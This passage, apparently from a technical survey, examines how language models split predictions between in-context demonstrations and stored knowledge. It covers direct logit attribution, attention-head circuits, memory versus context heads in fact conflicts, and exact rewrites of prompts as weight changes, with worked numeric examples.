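Gao and Gao found the extra heads that help copy labels such as "animal" by measuring how individual components affect the margin. Every component adds its output to the same residual stream, so the margin can be written as a sum with one term for each attention head and MLP. The terms show which components contributed directly to the answer, but not whether the information came from the prompt or from the model's weights.

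### Direct logit attribution

Let $x$ be the residual stream at the last position after the final layer. It is the sum of the last token's embedding $e$, the head outputs $a_i$ and the MLP outputs $m_l$. Many models then divide $x$ by its root mean square, $\rho$, and multiply each coordinate by a learned constant before the unembedding. For two candidates $y$ and $y'$, let $w$ be the difference between their unembedding vectors, with each coordinate multiplied by the same constant. The margin is then

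$$z_y - z_{y'} = \frac{1}{\rho}\left(w\cdot e + \sum_i w\cdot a_i + \sum_l w\cdot m_l\right)$$

Dividing each term by $\rho$ gives a component's direct contribution in nats. Calculating these contributions is called direct logit attribution. Path expansion also writes a logit as a sum, but it traces every term back to a token, which an MLP's nonlinearity prevents. Direct logit attribution works with MLPs because it takes their outputs as given.

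The formula is exact for any single prompt because it only rearranges a sum. When Gao and Gao added up the contributions in Qwen3-4B, the total differed from the model's margin by 0.045 nats on average. A network with random weights would also pass this check, so passing it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't support any explanation of how the model works.

Removing a component can change the shared factor $\rho$, which rescales the contributions of the remaining components. Suppose a head and two MLPs have projections onto $w$ of 6, 3 and −1, and $\rho = 2$. Their contributions are 3, 1.5 and −0.5 nats, for a margin of 4 nats. If we delete the head's output and $\rho$ falls to 1.25, the MLPs' contributions become 2.4 and −0.8 nats, even though their outputs haven't changed. The margin is then 1.6 nats, not the 1 nat we would get by subtracting the head's original contribution. Removing a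 component whose projection onto $w$ is zero can also change the margin, by changing $\rho$.

Deleting a head usually changes the outputs of later MLPs as well, so direct contributions don't predict what would happen without a component.

### Components as classifiers

*When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2024) uses direct contributions to treat every head and MLP as a separate classifier. A component's prediction is the label whose logit it adds the most to. The paper tests four language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, with three or four demonstrations per prompt.

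Some individual components were more accurate than the full model. In Llama-2-7B, the best component for each task averaged 66.6% accuracy, compared with 61.2% for the full model and 41.7% for guessing. The worst averaged 24.5%. Chang and colleagues picked these components by their test scores, which overstates the best one's accuracy, but the advantage sometimes carried over to new data. For example, a component chosen on film reviews scored 94.9% on Yelp reviews, where the full model scored 84.7%.

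Between 23% and 30% of components gave the same label to every test example. The most biased ones kept predicting "negative" even when every demonstration was positive, or "positive" when every demonstration was negative. Neither the query nor the demonstrations changed the prediction, as would happen if the memory part were only a preference for a label word.

Three of the five worst heads on film reviews attended strongly to the label words in the demonstrations, and more to the correct label than to the wrong one on over 70% of test examples. But the more they attended to "positive", the less they added to its logit. Since heads can use the demonstrations correctly and still lower the correct label's logit, the context part of a logit can include large terms of both signs.

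Chang and colleagues then gave each component a learned weight:

$$z = \sum_j w_j\, g_j$$

Here $g_j$ contains component $j$'s contributions to the labels' logits, and the ordinary model has every weight $w_j = 1$. Three or four of the 24 labelled examples went in the prompt, and the weights were fitted to the rest. This beat putting all 24 in the prompt by 6.0 percentage points in Llama-2-7B and by 1.6 to 5.1 points in the other models. In Llama-2-7B, the original short prompt scored 61.2%, rescaling the label probabilities with the same examples scored 67.7%, and reweighting scored 69.8%. Most of the improvement over the short prompt could therefore have come from correcting a preference for certain labels.

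Setting a component's weight to zero leaves all the other contributions unchanged, unlike deleting the component. The fitted weights improve the final sum, but a component with a high weight could be supplying information either remembered from training or copied from the context.

### How a demonstrated label reaches the answer

Gao and Gao also traced the earlier steps, mostly using arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers attend from each label back to its sentence and add the sentence's class to the label's residual stream. About ninety heads in later layers, the readers, compare the query's class with these stored classes and copy the labels that match. Heads in the last six layers, the copiers, then turn the result into logits.

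A demonstration's stored class and its label affect different parts of attention. A head uses keys to decide where to attend and values to decide what to copy. Exchanging the two labels throughout a prompt affected the answer mostly through the values at the label positions. Replacing a demonstration's sentence with one from the other class affected the answer mostly through the keys. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class and length had almost no effect.

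Another 24 heads, the brakes, lower the logit of the label that appeared most recently. Removing them together raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. Without the brakes, however, the model preferred whichever label came last, because the readers give more weight to recent demonstrations and the brakes normally offset this. Removing twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats. Removing any single head lowered it by at most 0.14 nats, so the circuit can't be reduced to a few heads.

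The table below breaks down the average margin with twelve demonstrations, using direct logit attribution. In the second column, a query from the other class replaces the original, but the margin is still calculated for the original answer.

| Contribution (nats) | Original query | Query from the other class | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, layers 30–35 | +0.66 | −0.46 | −1.12 |
| Attention, layers 21–29 | +0.14 | −0.22 | −0.36 |
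| Late MLPs | −0.11 | +0.14 | +0.25 |
| Everything else | −0.01 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Total | +0.68 | −0.65 | −1.33 |

The last six attention layers contribute nearly all of the original margin. Fourteen heads account for half of the change, and 46 account for 80%.

Averaged over prompts, the late MLPs push against whichever label attention favours. Their contribution therefore depends on the current prompt, and it would be wrong to count the −0.11 as the memory part. Gao and Gao describe these MLPs as a prior towards the label seen most often, but a fixed preference for one label would not change when only the query does, and it would largely cancel in the average if each label is right about half the time.

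### The last writer and the source

To find where the copiers' information came from, Gao and Gao compared pairs of prompts that differed only in the class of one sentence. They ran the model on the original prompt but replaced the outputs of twenty readers with their outputs on the changed prompt. They repeated this with the inputs to the late attention heads held at their original values, and then with the inputs to the late MLPs held at theirs as well. Any remaining effect reached the logits without passing through those components.

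| Change in margin (nats) | Invented-word labels | foo/bar |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt changed | −1.80 | −0.95 |
| Only the twenty readers' outputs changed | −1.08 | −0.54 |
| Late attention inputs also held fixed | −0.81 | −0.35 |
| Late MLP inputs held fixed as well | −0.39 | −0.19 |

The readers carry almost 60% of the effect, far more than they contribute to the logits directly. With the invented words as labels, about 25% of what they carry reaches the logits through late attention heads, 39% through late MLPs and 36% directly. With foo and bar, the shares are 35%, 30% and 35%. An MLP can therefore write a label that the model learned from the demonstrations, and direct logit attribution would attribute the label to the MLP.

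The late MLPs opposed the change of query in the direct account but pass on the readers' effect here. These results are compatible because an MLP's direct contribution is its response to everything in its input, whereas this experiment isolates its response to twenty heads. The prompts also differed. The researchers held the MLPs fixed only after the attention heads, and the reverse order could change the exact percentages.

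The routes also vary between models. In SmolLM3-3B the shares were 36%, 27% and 37%. In Llama-3.2-3B, holding the late components fixed did not reduce the readers' effect, so the readers apparently write directly to the logits.

### The gate

The readers copy much less when each label appears only once in the prompt. Qwen3-4B gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six.

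Gao and Gao traced this to a gate, a direction in the residual stream that signals whether any label has appeared twice. It works by changing how much attention the readers give to the first token of the prompt. These heads put the attention they don't use elsewhere on that token, which researchers call an attention sink. If $n$ of the $N$ labels match the query, the share of a reader's attention on the matching labels is

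$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N-n) + r + e^{S}}$$

where $L$ and $S$ are the attention scores of a matching label and the sink, relative to a label that does not match, and $r$ covers all other tokens. Suppose two of four labels match, $L = 2$, $S = 4$ and $r = 0$. The matching labels then get 21% of the attention. Lowering the sink's score by 3.25 nats, the effect of the gate on one of the readers, raises their share to 78%.

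The formula, with constants fitted for each head, came within 0.1 of the measured attention share for 127 of 140 heads on prompts with twelve demonstrations. It failed on prompts with eighteen, predicting too much attention for over 90% of heads. Each head's total attention to matching labels stayed nearly constant, so additional demonstrations divided it among more labels.

The researchers first disabled sixteen early heads that detect repeated labels. Adding the gate signal to the residual stream then raised the margin by 0.58 nats when no label repeated. Removing the signal from only the readers' queries, which determine where they attend, lowered the gain to 0.43 nats. About a quarter of the effect therefore passes through the readers' attention as the formula describes. The researchers could not identify the components responsible for the rest.

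A gate like this need not favour either label, so its direct contribution to the margin can be zero even though it determines how much the readers contribute. A list of direct contributions leaves out this interaction. The gate of Chan, Chen and colleagues weights a memorised prediction against a contextual one, whereas here the alternative to copying is attending to the sink, which favours no label.

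Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch to find out why a gate develops. No gate appeared when copying always gave the right answer. When they made the correct label unpredictable on prompts without repeated labels, a gate appeared in all four runs that learned the task. These results agree with the idea that training sets a gate according to when each source is useful.

### What replaces a removed head

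To test whether the heads they had named were enough, Gao and Gao kept only those heads and the late MLPs at the query position and replaced the output of every other head. The result depended on the replacement. When they used each head's average output on ordinary text, keeping the named heads worked no better than keeping random heads or none at all. When they used each head's output on another prompt with the same pair of labels, keeping 79 named heads preserved roughly half to 60% of the margin.

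The test is sensitive to the source of the replacement outputs. An earlier version mistakenly took them from the next prompt in the dataset, which had the same sentences in the same arrangement but a different pair of labels. With the labels foo and bar, this error made the 79 heads appear to produce a margin 0.49 nats above the intact model's 0.55. After correction, their margin was 0.28 nats below the intact model's.

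Later, Gao and Gao enlarged the set to 189 heads, which produced larger margins than the intact model's. With foo and bar, the margin was 0.89 nats higher, about 2.6 times the original. The circuit therefore doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour exactly, although they call it complete in the layers that do the copying. They attribute the excess margin to the omission of components that would reduce it.

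They had added 110 of these heads while studying labels with natural meanings, such as "animal" and "food". Only about a quarter of $R$, the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, remained with the original set, compared with nearly all of it with all 189 heads. When the labels were arbitrary, the largest of the added heads attended to matching labels in the same way but barely affected the margin. This fits the explanation that ordinary words are easier to copy, although the demonstrations might instead have more effect when they agree with a word's meaning.

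Many heads in the Qwen3 models also suppress what the model learned in training. Removing each of these heads separately raised $P$, the part of the logits that follows the words' usual meanings. The increases added up to 1.7 nats in the smallest model and 4.0 in the largest. This stronger suppression helps explain why larger models follow swapped labels more readily, although removing all the heads together could have a different total effect.

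The circuit account applies to two-class tasks with short sentences and at most twelve demonstrations. It does not cover instructions, long answers or tasks with many classes. The detailed work used three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the tests of model size went up to 8 billion.

### Heads in conflicts between prompt and memory

The weights contain no competing answer for foo and bar. Several studies have therefore used prompts that contradict a fact the model knows to label heads as contextual or parametric (memory-based). Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, calculated how much each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B favoured Warsaw over London after the false statement that Poland's capital is London. They used the term "memory heads" for those that consistently favoured the remembered city and "in-context heads"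 for those that favoured the city in the prompt.

The labels were then tested by multiplying the output of one head at a time by a constant. Multiplying a single memory head's output by −0.7 raised the rate of answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86% and lowered the rate of memorised answers from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head raised the rate of memorised answers only to 50%. A negative factor is a stronger intervention than removal. If a head normally favours the memorised answer, Warsaw, over the prompt's answer, London, by 1 nat, a factor of −0.7 makes it favour London by 0.7 nats. That changes the logit difference by 1.7 nats before later layers respond, whereas removing the head would change it by 1 nat.

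The head seems to specialise in geography rather than in memory generally. Its weights mainly promote geographical words, and the intervention did not work on CounterFact, a dataset of facts and false alternatives from many subjects. It made both kinds of answer less common there and invalid answers more common. Yu and colleagues also say that favouring the memorised capital may not be the head's only function.

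Ortu, Jin and colleagues (*Competition of Mechanisms*, 2024) used CounterFact to build prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They classified heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B by the same kind of logit difference, in this example between Google and Apple. In GPT-2 small, two heads supplied 70% of the heads' total direct support for the true answer.

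Surprisingly, both heads attended mainly to "Google". They favoured Apple by lowering Google's logit, and added less to Apple's logit than the average head in their layers did. They use information from the prompt, even though their effect on the margin makes them look like memory heads. Lowering Google's logit by 1 nat has the same effect on the margin as raising Apple's by 1 nat. Because logits have no absolute zero, telling these changes apart requires comparing with other tokens or, as Ortu and colleagues did, with other heads.

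Multiplying the two heads' attention to "Google" by five confirmed their role. The true answer then won on 50% of GPT-2's prompts, up from 4%. Removing both heads instead lowered the rate to 0.65%. In Pythia-6.9B, strengthening three attention weights in the same way raised the rate from 30% to 50%.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced these results in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* but found several limits. Without the false statement, GPT-2 small's top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts, so many prompts had not tested a conflict with a fact the model could recall. When they sorted the original prompts by subject, strengthening the two heads made true answers more common than false ones in only three categories, including cars and computers. Product names in the car and computer prompts often contain the company's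 name, as in "Honda Aviator", so the model could have copied the true answer from the prompt instead of recalling it.

Rewriting the second sentence as a question raised GPT-2's share of true answers from 5% to 50% without any change to the heads, as large an effect as the intervention had. When Dotsinski and colleagues also strengthened the two heads, only 175 of 4,329 prompts still produced the false answer, but more than 1,300 produced neither answer. We would expect this if the heads suppress the copied word without recalling the true one. Dotsinski and colleagues could not find such influential heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Disabling the head that most favoured the false answer, or strengthening two that favoured the true one, raised that model's share of true answers only from 15% to about 22%.

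The other studies used a single kind of conflict, whereas *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* compared several. It classified heads in Gemma-2B by how removing them changed the answer probabilities. When the prompt contained one false sentence, removing each of four heads individually raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.11 to 0.18. When a coherent paragraph supported the false answer, removing two of these heads individually lowered that probability by 0.17 and 0.13. These two heads can therefore promote either the prompt's answer or the one stored in the weights, and a label assigned on one kind of prompt may be wrong on another.

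The effects of removing several heads were not additive either. With a coherent false paragraph, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most effective head raised it to 0.12 and removing three raised it to 0.24, but removing ten raised it only to 0.14. The paper suggests that changing earlier heads alters what later ones do. Its own method therefore records the chosen heads' outputs on an unmodified run and adds scaled copies of them on a second run.

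A head's label also depends on the test used to assign it. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) found that only five of the top twenty heads that copy words from the prompt were also among the top twenty that control attention to relevant passages. Heads do show some specialisation by task. In all but one of the models it tested, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that the heads whose outputs convey a task to the model were largely different for recalling facts and for understanding a text.

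### Attention, MLPs and the two sources

*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) summarises the usual view that MLPs store knowledge from training and induction heads copy from the prompt. Some evidence supports this division. Ortu and colleagues found that GPT-2's first MLP layer roughly doubled the true answer's logit at the position of the subject, such as "iPhone". *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites experiments in which MLPs overwrote information from the prompt with memorised knowledge.

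Gao and Gao report that removing most MLPs lowered the margin by 3.8 nats with natural labels and by only 1.1 with arbitrary ones. For Qwen3-4B, whose margins are 5.40 and 1.62 nats, these losses would be 70% and 68% of the margin. The MLPs would then be about equally important in both cases, perhaps because the model needs them to understand the sentences whatever the labels are. The larger loss with natural labels would therefore be weak evidence that the words' meanings are in the MLPs.

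Attention heads can also store facts. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head whose weights map countries to capitals. When it attends to a country's name, the correct capital is often among the five tokens it promotes most. Another head passes on the country's name without converting it to the capital and is also active in tasks that rely only on in-context learning.

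Attention is the only way for information to move between positions, so any effect of a demonstration on the answer must pass through an attention head. However, an MLP may then write that effect to the logit. Conversely, an MLP may recall Warsaw at the position of "Poland", and a later head may move it to the end of the prompt. Counting all attention contributions as context and all MLP contributions as memory would assign both cases to the wrong source.

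Finding whether a prediction comes from the prompt or from stored knowledge requires changing one of them and following the effect through the network. Removing components is less reliable. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that removing most of the MLP neurons under study barely changed a model's predictions, and suggests that attention weights may store much of the knowledge. But removing most of the neurons would also have little effect if they stored the same facts redundantly. Augenstein also found that documents retrieved to check real claims rarely conflict directly with the model's memory. Heads identified with artificial contradictions may therefore matter less in ordinary use, where the prompt and memory usually support the same answer.

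## Rewriting the prompt as a change to the weights

A model with demonstrations in its prompt may give the same output as a model with slightly different weights and no demonstrations. Several researchers have worked out what those weights would be. Their equations, even when exact, don't show that the original weights supply the memory part of a prediction and the change in weights supplies the context part.

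### A gate inside one attention head

A simpler exact result applies to a single attention head. Let $s_j$ be the head's attention score for position $j$, and divide the positions into the demonstrations $D$ and the query's own tokens $Q$. Softmax divides every $e^{s_j}$ by the same total, so the head's output $o$ is a weighted average:

$$o = \lambda\, o_D + (1-\lambda)\, o_Q, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sum_{j \in D} e^{s_j}}{\sum_{j \in D} e^{s_j} + \sum_{j \in Q} e^{s_j}}$$

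Here $o_D$ is what the head would output if it attended only to the demonstrations, and $o_Q$ is what it would output if it attended only to the query tokens. The weight $\lambda$ is the total share of the head's attention that goes to the demonstrations.

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives an early derivation and applies it to prefix tuning, which trains extra vectors for the heads to attend to and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *LaMemo* (2022) uses an attention mass in a similar way to mix older and newer representations of earlier text.

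Suppose $o_D$ would add 3 nats to London's margin over Warsaw, $o_Q$ would add −2, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. The head contributes $0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 2 = 2$ nats. Without the demonstrations it would contribute −2, so the demonstrations raise its contribution by 4 nats. Their own term accounts for 2.4 of those nats. The other 1.6 come from the query's term, which shrinks from −2 to −0.4 because the query tokens receive less attention.

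The attention mass therefore acts as a gate, but it weights an average of vectors inside one head, whereas the gated predictors of Chan, Chen and colleagues average probabilities at the output. It also doesn't split the final logit into in-context and in-weights parts. After the first layer, the query tokens' vectors can already contain information that earlier heads copied from the demonstrations, so $o_Q$ can depend on the context. $o_D$ also depends on the weights, which determine what the head extracts from each demonstration. Later MLPs then process the two together.

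Added text can affect a head's output more by reducing its attention to the query than through what the head copies from it. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, put irrelevant text in front of questions. Adding "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered Berlin's logit by 1.1 nats. They selected heads that attended to the irrelevant text and supported the right answer less when it was present, then split each head's output into the part read from that text and the part read from elsewhere. The part from the irrelevant text promoted words in that text, but on average it had almost no direct effect on the right answer's logit. The loss came from the part read from elsewhere. Selecting heads this way guaranteed that their support would fall, but not which part would account for the fall. If we counted only what these heads read from the added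 text as the effect of context, we would miss most of the harm that the text does through them.

Blocking a head's attention to the added text also increases its attention to the rest of the prompt. If the added text had a share $a$ of the attention, softmax multiplies the remaining weights by $1/(1-a)$, which is 5 when $a = 0.8$. Blocking this attention in about ten heads per model restored 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text, averaged over four tasks.

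### Linear attention and gradient descent

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, obtained a weight change by removing softmax from attention. For a head with query vector $q$, this gives

$$\tilde F(q) = \big(W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}}\big)\, q, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{ICL}} = \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top$$

where $x'_i$ is the vector of the $i$th demonstration token, and $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the head's key and value matrices. $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ is the same kind of sum over the query's own tokens, and gives the head's output in the zero-shot case, without demonstrations. In this simplified head, the demonstrations add one fixed matrix that works for every $q$.

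Gradient descent on a linear layer also adds a sum of such products to its weights, each an error signal times an input. By analogy, Dai and colleagues called the vectors $W_V x'_i$ "meta-gradients" and described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

"Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?" (Dai et al., 2023) compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on six classification tasks, using GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Each model either saw up to 32 demonstrations in its prompt or was fine-tuned on them for one pass, which changed only its key and value matrices. Of the queries that fine-tuning corrected, in-context learning also corrected 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger. The two methods changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.23, compared with about zero for random changes.

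The overlap in corrected answers is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. In-context learning was much more accurate than fine-tuning on most tasks (92.7% against 73.9% on one set of film reviews, for example), so it would probably have corrected most of the same queries even if the two methods worked differently. A cosine similarity of 0.19 is well above chance, but it corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees, which is close to perpendicular.

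Without softmax, the attention weights no longer have to sum to one, so adding demonstrations leaves the zero-shot term unchanged. In the earlier example with softmax, that term shrank from −2 to −0.4. Also, the error signal in gradient descent depends on how far a prediction is from its label, but $W_V x'_i$ need not measure any error.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, point out that any sequence of weight changes can be written as gradient descent if we can choose a new loss at each step. To add a matrix $G$, for example, we can choose the loss $-\text{trace}(G^\top W)$, whose gradient is $-G$. Writing the changes as gradient descent therefore doesn't show that the model is reducing its error on the demonstrations.

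With suitably chosen weights, a linear attention layer can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent on a regression task given in the prompt. Dherin and colleagues construct such weights, following earlier work by von Oswald and colleagues. Suppose the demonstrations are the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the initial slope is 0 and the step size is 0.1. The gradient of half the total squared error is −10, so the slope becomes 1 and the layer predicts 3 for an input of 3. More steps would bring the prediction closer to the correct answer, 6. The construction does not prove that trained language models implement gradient descent.

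### An exact change to the MLP

The main result of Dherin and colleagues keeps softmax and puts the change in the MLP. For now, ignore the skip connections, which form the residual stream. Let $a$ be the attention output at the last position without the demonstrations, $a_C$ the output with them, and $\delta = a_C - a$. The MLP first multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. To get the same result from $a$ as the original matrix gets from $a_C$, we need a change $\Delta W$ such that

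$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C = W a + W\delta$$

and therefore $\Delta W\, a = W\delta$. As long as $a$ is not zero, one solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\, a^\top}{a^\top a}$$

because multiplying by $a$ cancels the denominator. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of $a^\top$, so it has rank one. The rest of the MLP receives the same numbers as it would with the demonstrations and gives the same output.

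For example, let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a_C = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then $\delta = (2, 0)^\top$, $W\delta = (2, 2)^\top$ and $a^\top a = 2$, which gives

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W + \Delta W)\,a = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

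The original matrix gives the same result with the demonstrations, since $W a_C = (3,\ 3-2)^\top = (3, 1)^\top$.

Other changes to $W$ also turn $a$ into $(3, 1)^\top$, such as adding 2 to both entries in its first column. Dherin and colleagues choose their solution because it has the smallest sum of squared entries and does not change the output for any input perpendicular to $a$.

With skip connections, the attention output also bypasses the MLP, and changing $W$ does not affect that route. The block without demonstrations is then missing exactly $\delta$, so Dherin and colleagues add $\delta$ to the MLP's output bias $b'$, a vector that the MLP adds to its result:

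$$W \to W + \Delta W, \qquad b' \to b' + \delta$$

In the example, the bias increases by $(2, 0)^\top$. For a stack of blocks, applying both changes in the first block makes the second block's input correct, and the procedure then repeats for each block above.

The identity holds for any prompt, even with untrained weights, and also when a recurrent network replaces the attention layer. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the two computations' outputs agreed to about one part in a million, which confirms the algebra but little else. A comparison with real fine-tuning is more informative. When Dherin and colleagues fine-tuned the MLP weights of a regression transformer on the same demonstrations, the error fell in much the same way as with the prompt-derived weight changes, and the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions. With a recurrent network in place of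 attention, the prompt-derived changes did not stabilize as the prompt grew.

### Extensions to current models

Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to other positions in the sequence and to blocks that normalise their inputs, but they still needed bias vectors. Many current models have none. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, found other parameters that can supply the missing $\delta$. In Google's Gemma models, the last step of the MLP multiplies each coordinate by a trained scale, so they change that scale:

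$$\Delta m_i = \frac{\delta_i}{h_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the MLP's output in coordinate $i$ before scaling. In models such as Llama and Falcon, a rank-one change to the MLP's last matrix does the same job. More generally, they proved that an exact change exists whenever some parameters can correct the MLP's input and others can shift its output by any amount. If a model normalised the MLP's output without a trainable scale, the output's size would have an upper limit and could not always make up for $\delta$. They know of no real model with this design.

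The formula for Gemma is sensitive to rounding because $h_i$ can be close to zero. In Gemma 3 1B, the changed model without the prompt chose the same tokens as the original model with the prompt when the calculation used 32-bit numbers. With a common 16-bit format, agreement fell to 87.5%. A version of the formula that avoids most of the division restored it to 100%.

To calculate these changes, Goldwaser and colleagues first run the original model with the full prompt and record each layer's output. They repeat the calculation for every generated token. The method therefore rewrites a computation the model has already done, and they caution that it doesn't show the transformer itself works by updating weights.

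The weight changes also don't show where the model uses the prompt. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many sets of changes give the same output and that, in theory, changing the final layer alone could reproduce the effect of the whole context. In their experiments, rounding errors made changing only the final layer unreliable, but changing only the last few layers worked almost as well as changing all of them.

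### One change for many queries

A change calculated for one query is not generally right for another. In the two-dimensional example, $\Delta W$ has no effect on a second query whose attention output is $(1, -1)^\top$, even if the demonstrations matter just as much to that query. Dherin and colleagues' change is exact for real attention, but only for a single query. Dai and colleagues use one matrix for all queries, which only approximates real attention.

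Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, look for one fixed change that is approximately right for many queries. For examples with attention outputs $a_i$ and differences $\delta_i$, they use

$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad \overline{\Delta W} = \Big(\sum_i W\delta_i a_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The vector is the average difference that the prompt makes, much like the steering vectors of Bigelow and colleagues. The matrix is the least-squares solution, which minimizes the total squared error over the examples. In practice, the method adds a penalty on large matrices and applies the changes in steps.

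They tested fixed changes in Gemma 3 1B, with these accuracies:

| Task | Original model with prompt | Changed model without prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Invented dictionary, 4 entries | 100% | 100% |
| Invented dictionary, 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

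A fixed change to the weights can therefore encode both a task and new facts, but accuracy on the invented dictionaries fell sharply when the questions were worded differently from the examples used to calculate the change. The method had partly fitted the form of those examples, whereas an exact change would adjust to each new question.

### What the identity separates

Before the MLP's nonlinearity, the identity gives the sum $Wa + W\delta$. If $a$ comes from the first attention layer, $Wa$ depends only on the query. But the nonlinearity then acts on both terms together. In the two-dimensional example, $Wa = (1, -1)^\top$ and $W\delta = (2, 2)^\top$. Suppose the nonlinearity is a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and a candidate's margin is the sum of the ReLU's two outputs.

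| Input to the ReLU | Output of the ReLU | Margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| $Wa = (1, -1)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 1 |
| $W\delta = (2, 2)$ | $(2, 2)$ | 4 |
| $Wa + W\delta = (3, 1)$ | $(3, 1)$ | 4 |

The separate margins add up to 5 nats, but the model's margin is 4. The identity gives the right total because it passes both terms through the ReLU together. For the same reason, it doesn't divide the 4 nats between them.

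Skip connections add a direct route from $\delta$ to the output. In a model with one block and no final rescaling, this route contributes separately to the margin, but the MLP's contribution still depends on both $a$ and $\delta$. In a deeper model, later blocks also process the direct part.

The change to the weights depends on the trained weights as well as the prompt, because $W$ appears in the formula for $\Delta W$. If further training doubled the first row of $W$ in the example and left the attention layer alone, the same demonstrations would give $W\delta = (4, 2)^\top$ and double the first row of $\Delta W$. Removing a memorised fact from $W$ could alter both $Wa$ and $W\delta$, so the two terms don't separate the contribution of memory from that of context.

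The weight change also depends on the no-context baseline, which determines $a$. Once we fix that baseline, applying all the weight changes has the same effect on the margin as restoring the removed text. In the example, both raise the margin from 1 to 4 nats. The context part is therefore 3 nats, the same as when we subtract the margin without context, and it again includes the whole interaction. The weight change describes differently how the model could arrive at those 3 nats, but it doesn't provide a new estimate of how many of them depend on memory.

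## Prompts that select or repeat what the weights store

The splits so far mostly treat the prompt and the weights as separate sources of an answer, but demonstrations can determine which stored answer a model uses without containing that answer. A prompt can also state a fact the weights already store, in which case the model might give the same answer without the statement. In both cases, it is hard to say what a context part and a memory part would measure.

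### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two ways of using demonstrations. In task recognition, the model works out which familiar task it faces and then answers from what it learned in training. In task learning, it picks up a new mapping from inputs to labels. If a model only recognises the task, it makes no difference which label goes with which input:

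$$p\big(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big) = p\big(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}\big)$$

where $x$ is the query and $(x_i, y_i)$ are the demonstrations. The right side contains the same inputs and labels without the pairing. Film reviews together with the words "positive" and "negative" identify a sentiment task even if we shuffle the labels.

Pan and colleagues separated task recognition from task learning on 16 classification datasets, using models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. To isolate recognition, they gave the demonstrations random labels. To isolate learning, they used numbers as labels, reassigned them for every prompt and removed any description of the task. With random labels, accuracy barely changed with model size or prompt length, and even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 percentage points above chance with eight demonstrations. With numbers, small models mostly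 did worse than with random labels, but accuracy rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with numbers as with the correct natural labels.

A margin between two labels can miss recognition completely. Suppose a model has these logits for the word after a film review:

| Next word | Without demonstrations | With demonstrations |
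|---|---|---|
| positive | 6 | 13 |
| negative | 5 | 12 |
| the | 10 | 10 |

The demonstrations change the answer from "the" to "positive", but "positive" leads "negative" by 1 nat in both columns. Context therefore contributed nothing to the lead over "negative", which came entirely from memory, but it contributed 7 nats to the lead over "the". The logits still add in this example, but the shares of context and memory depend on which word we compare the answer with.

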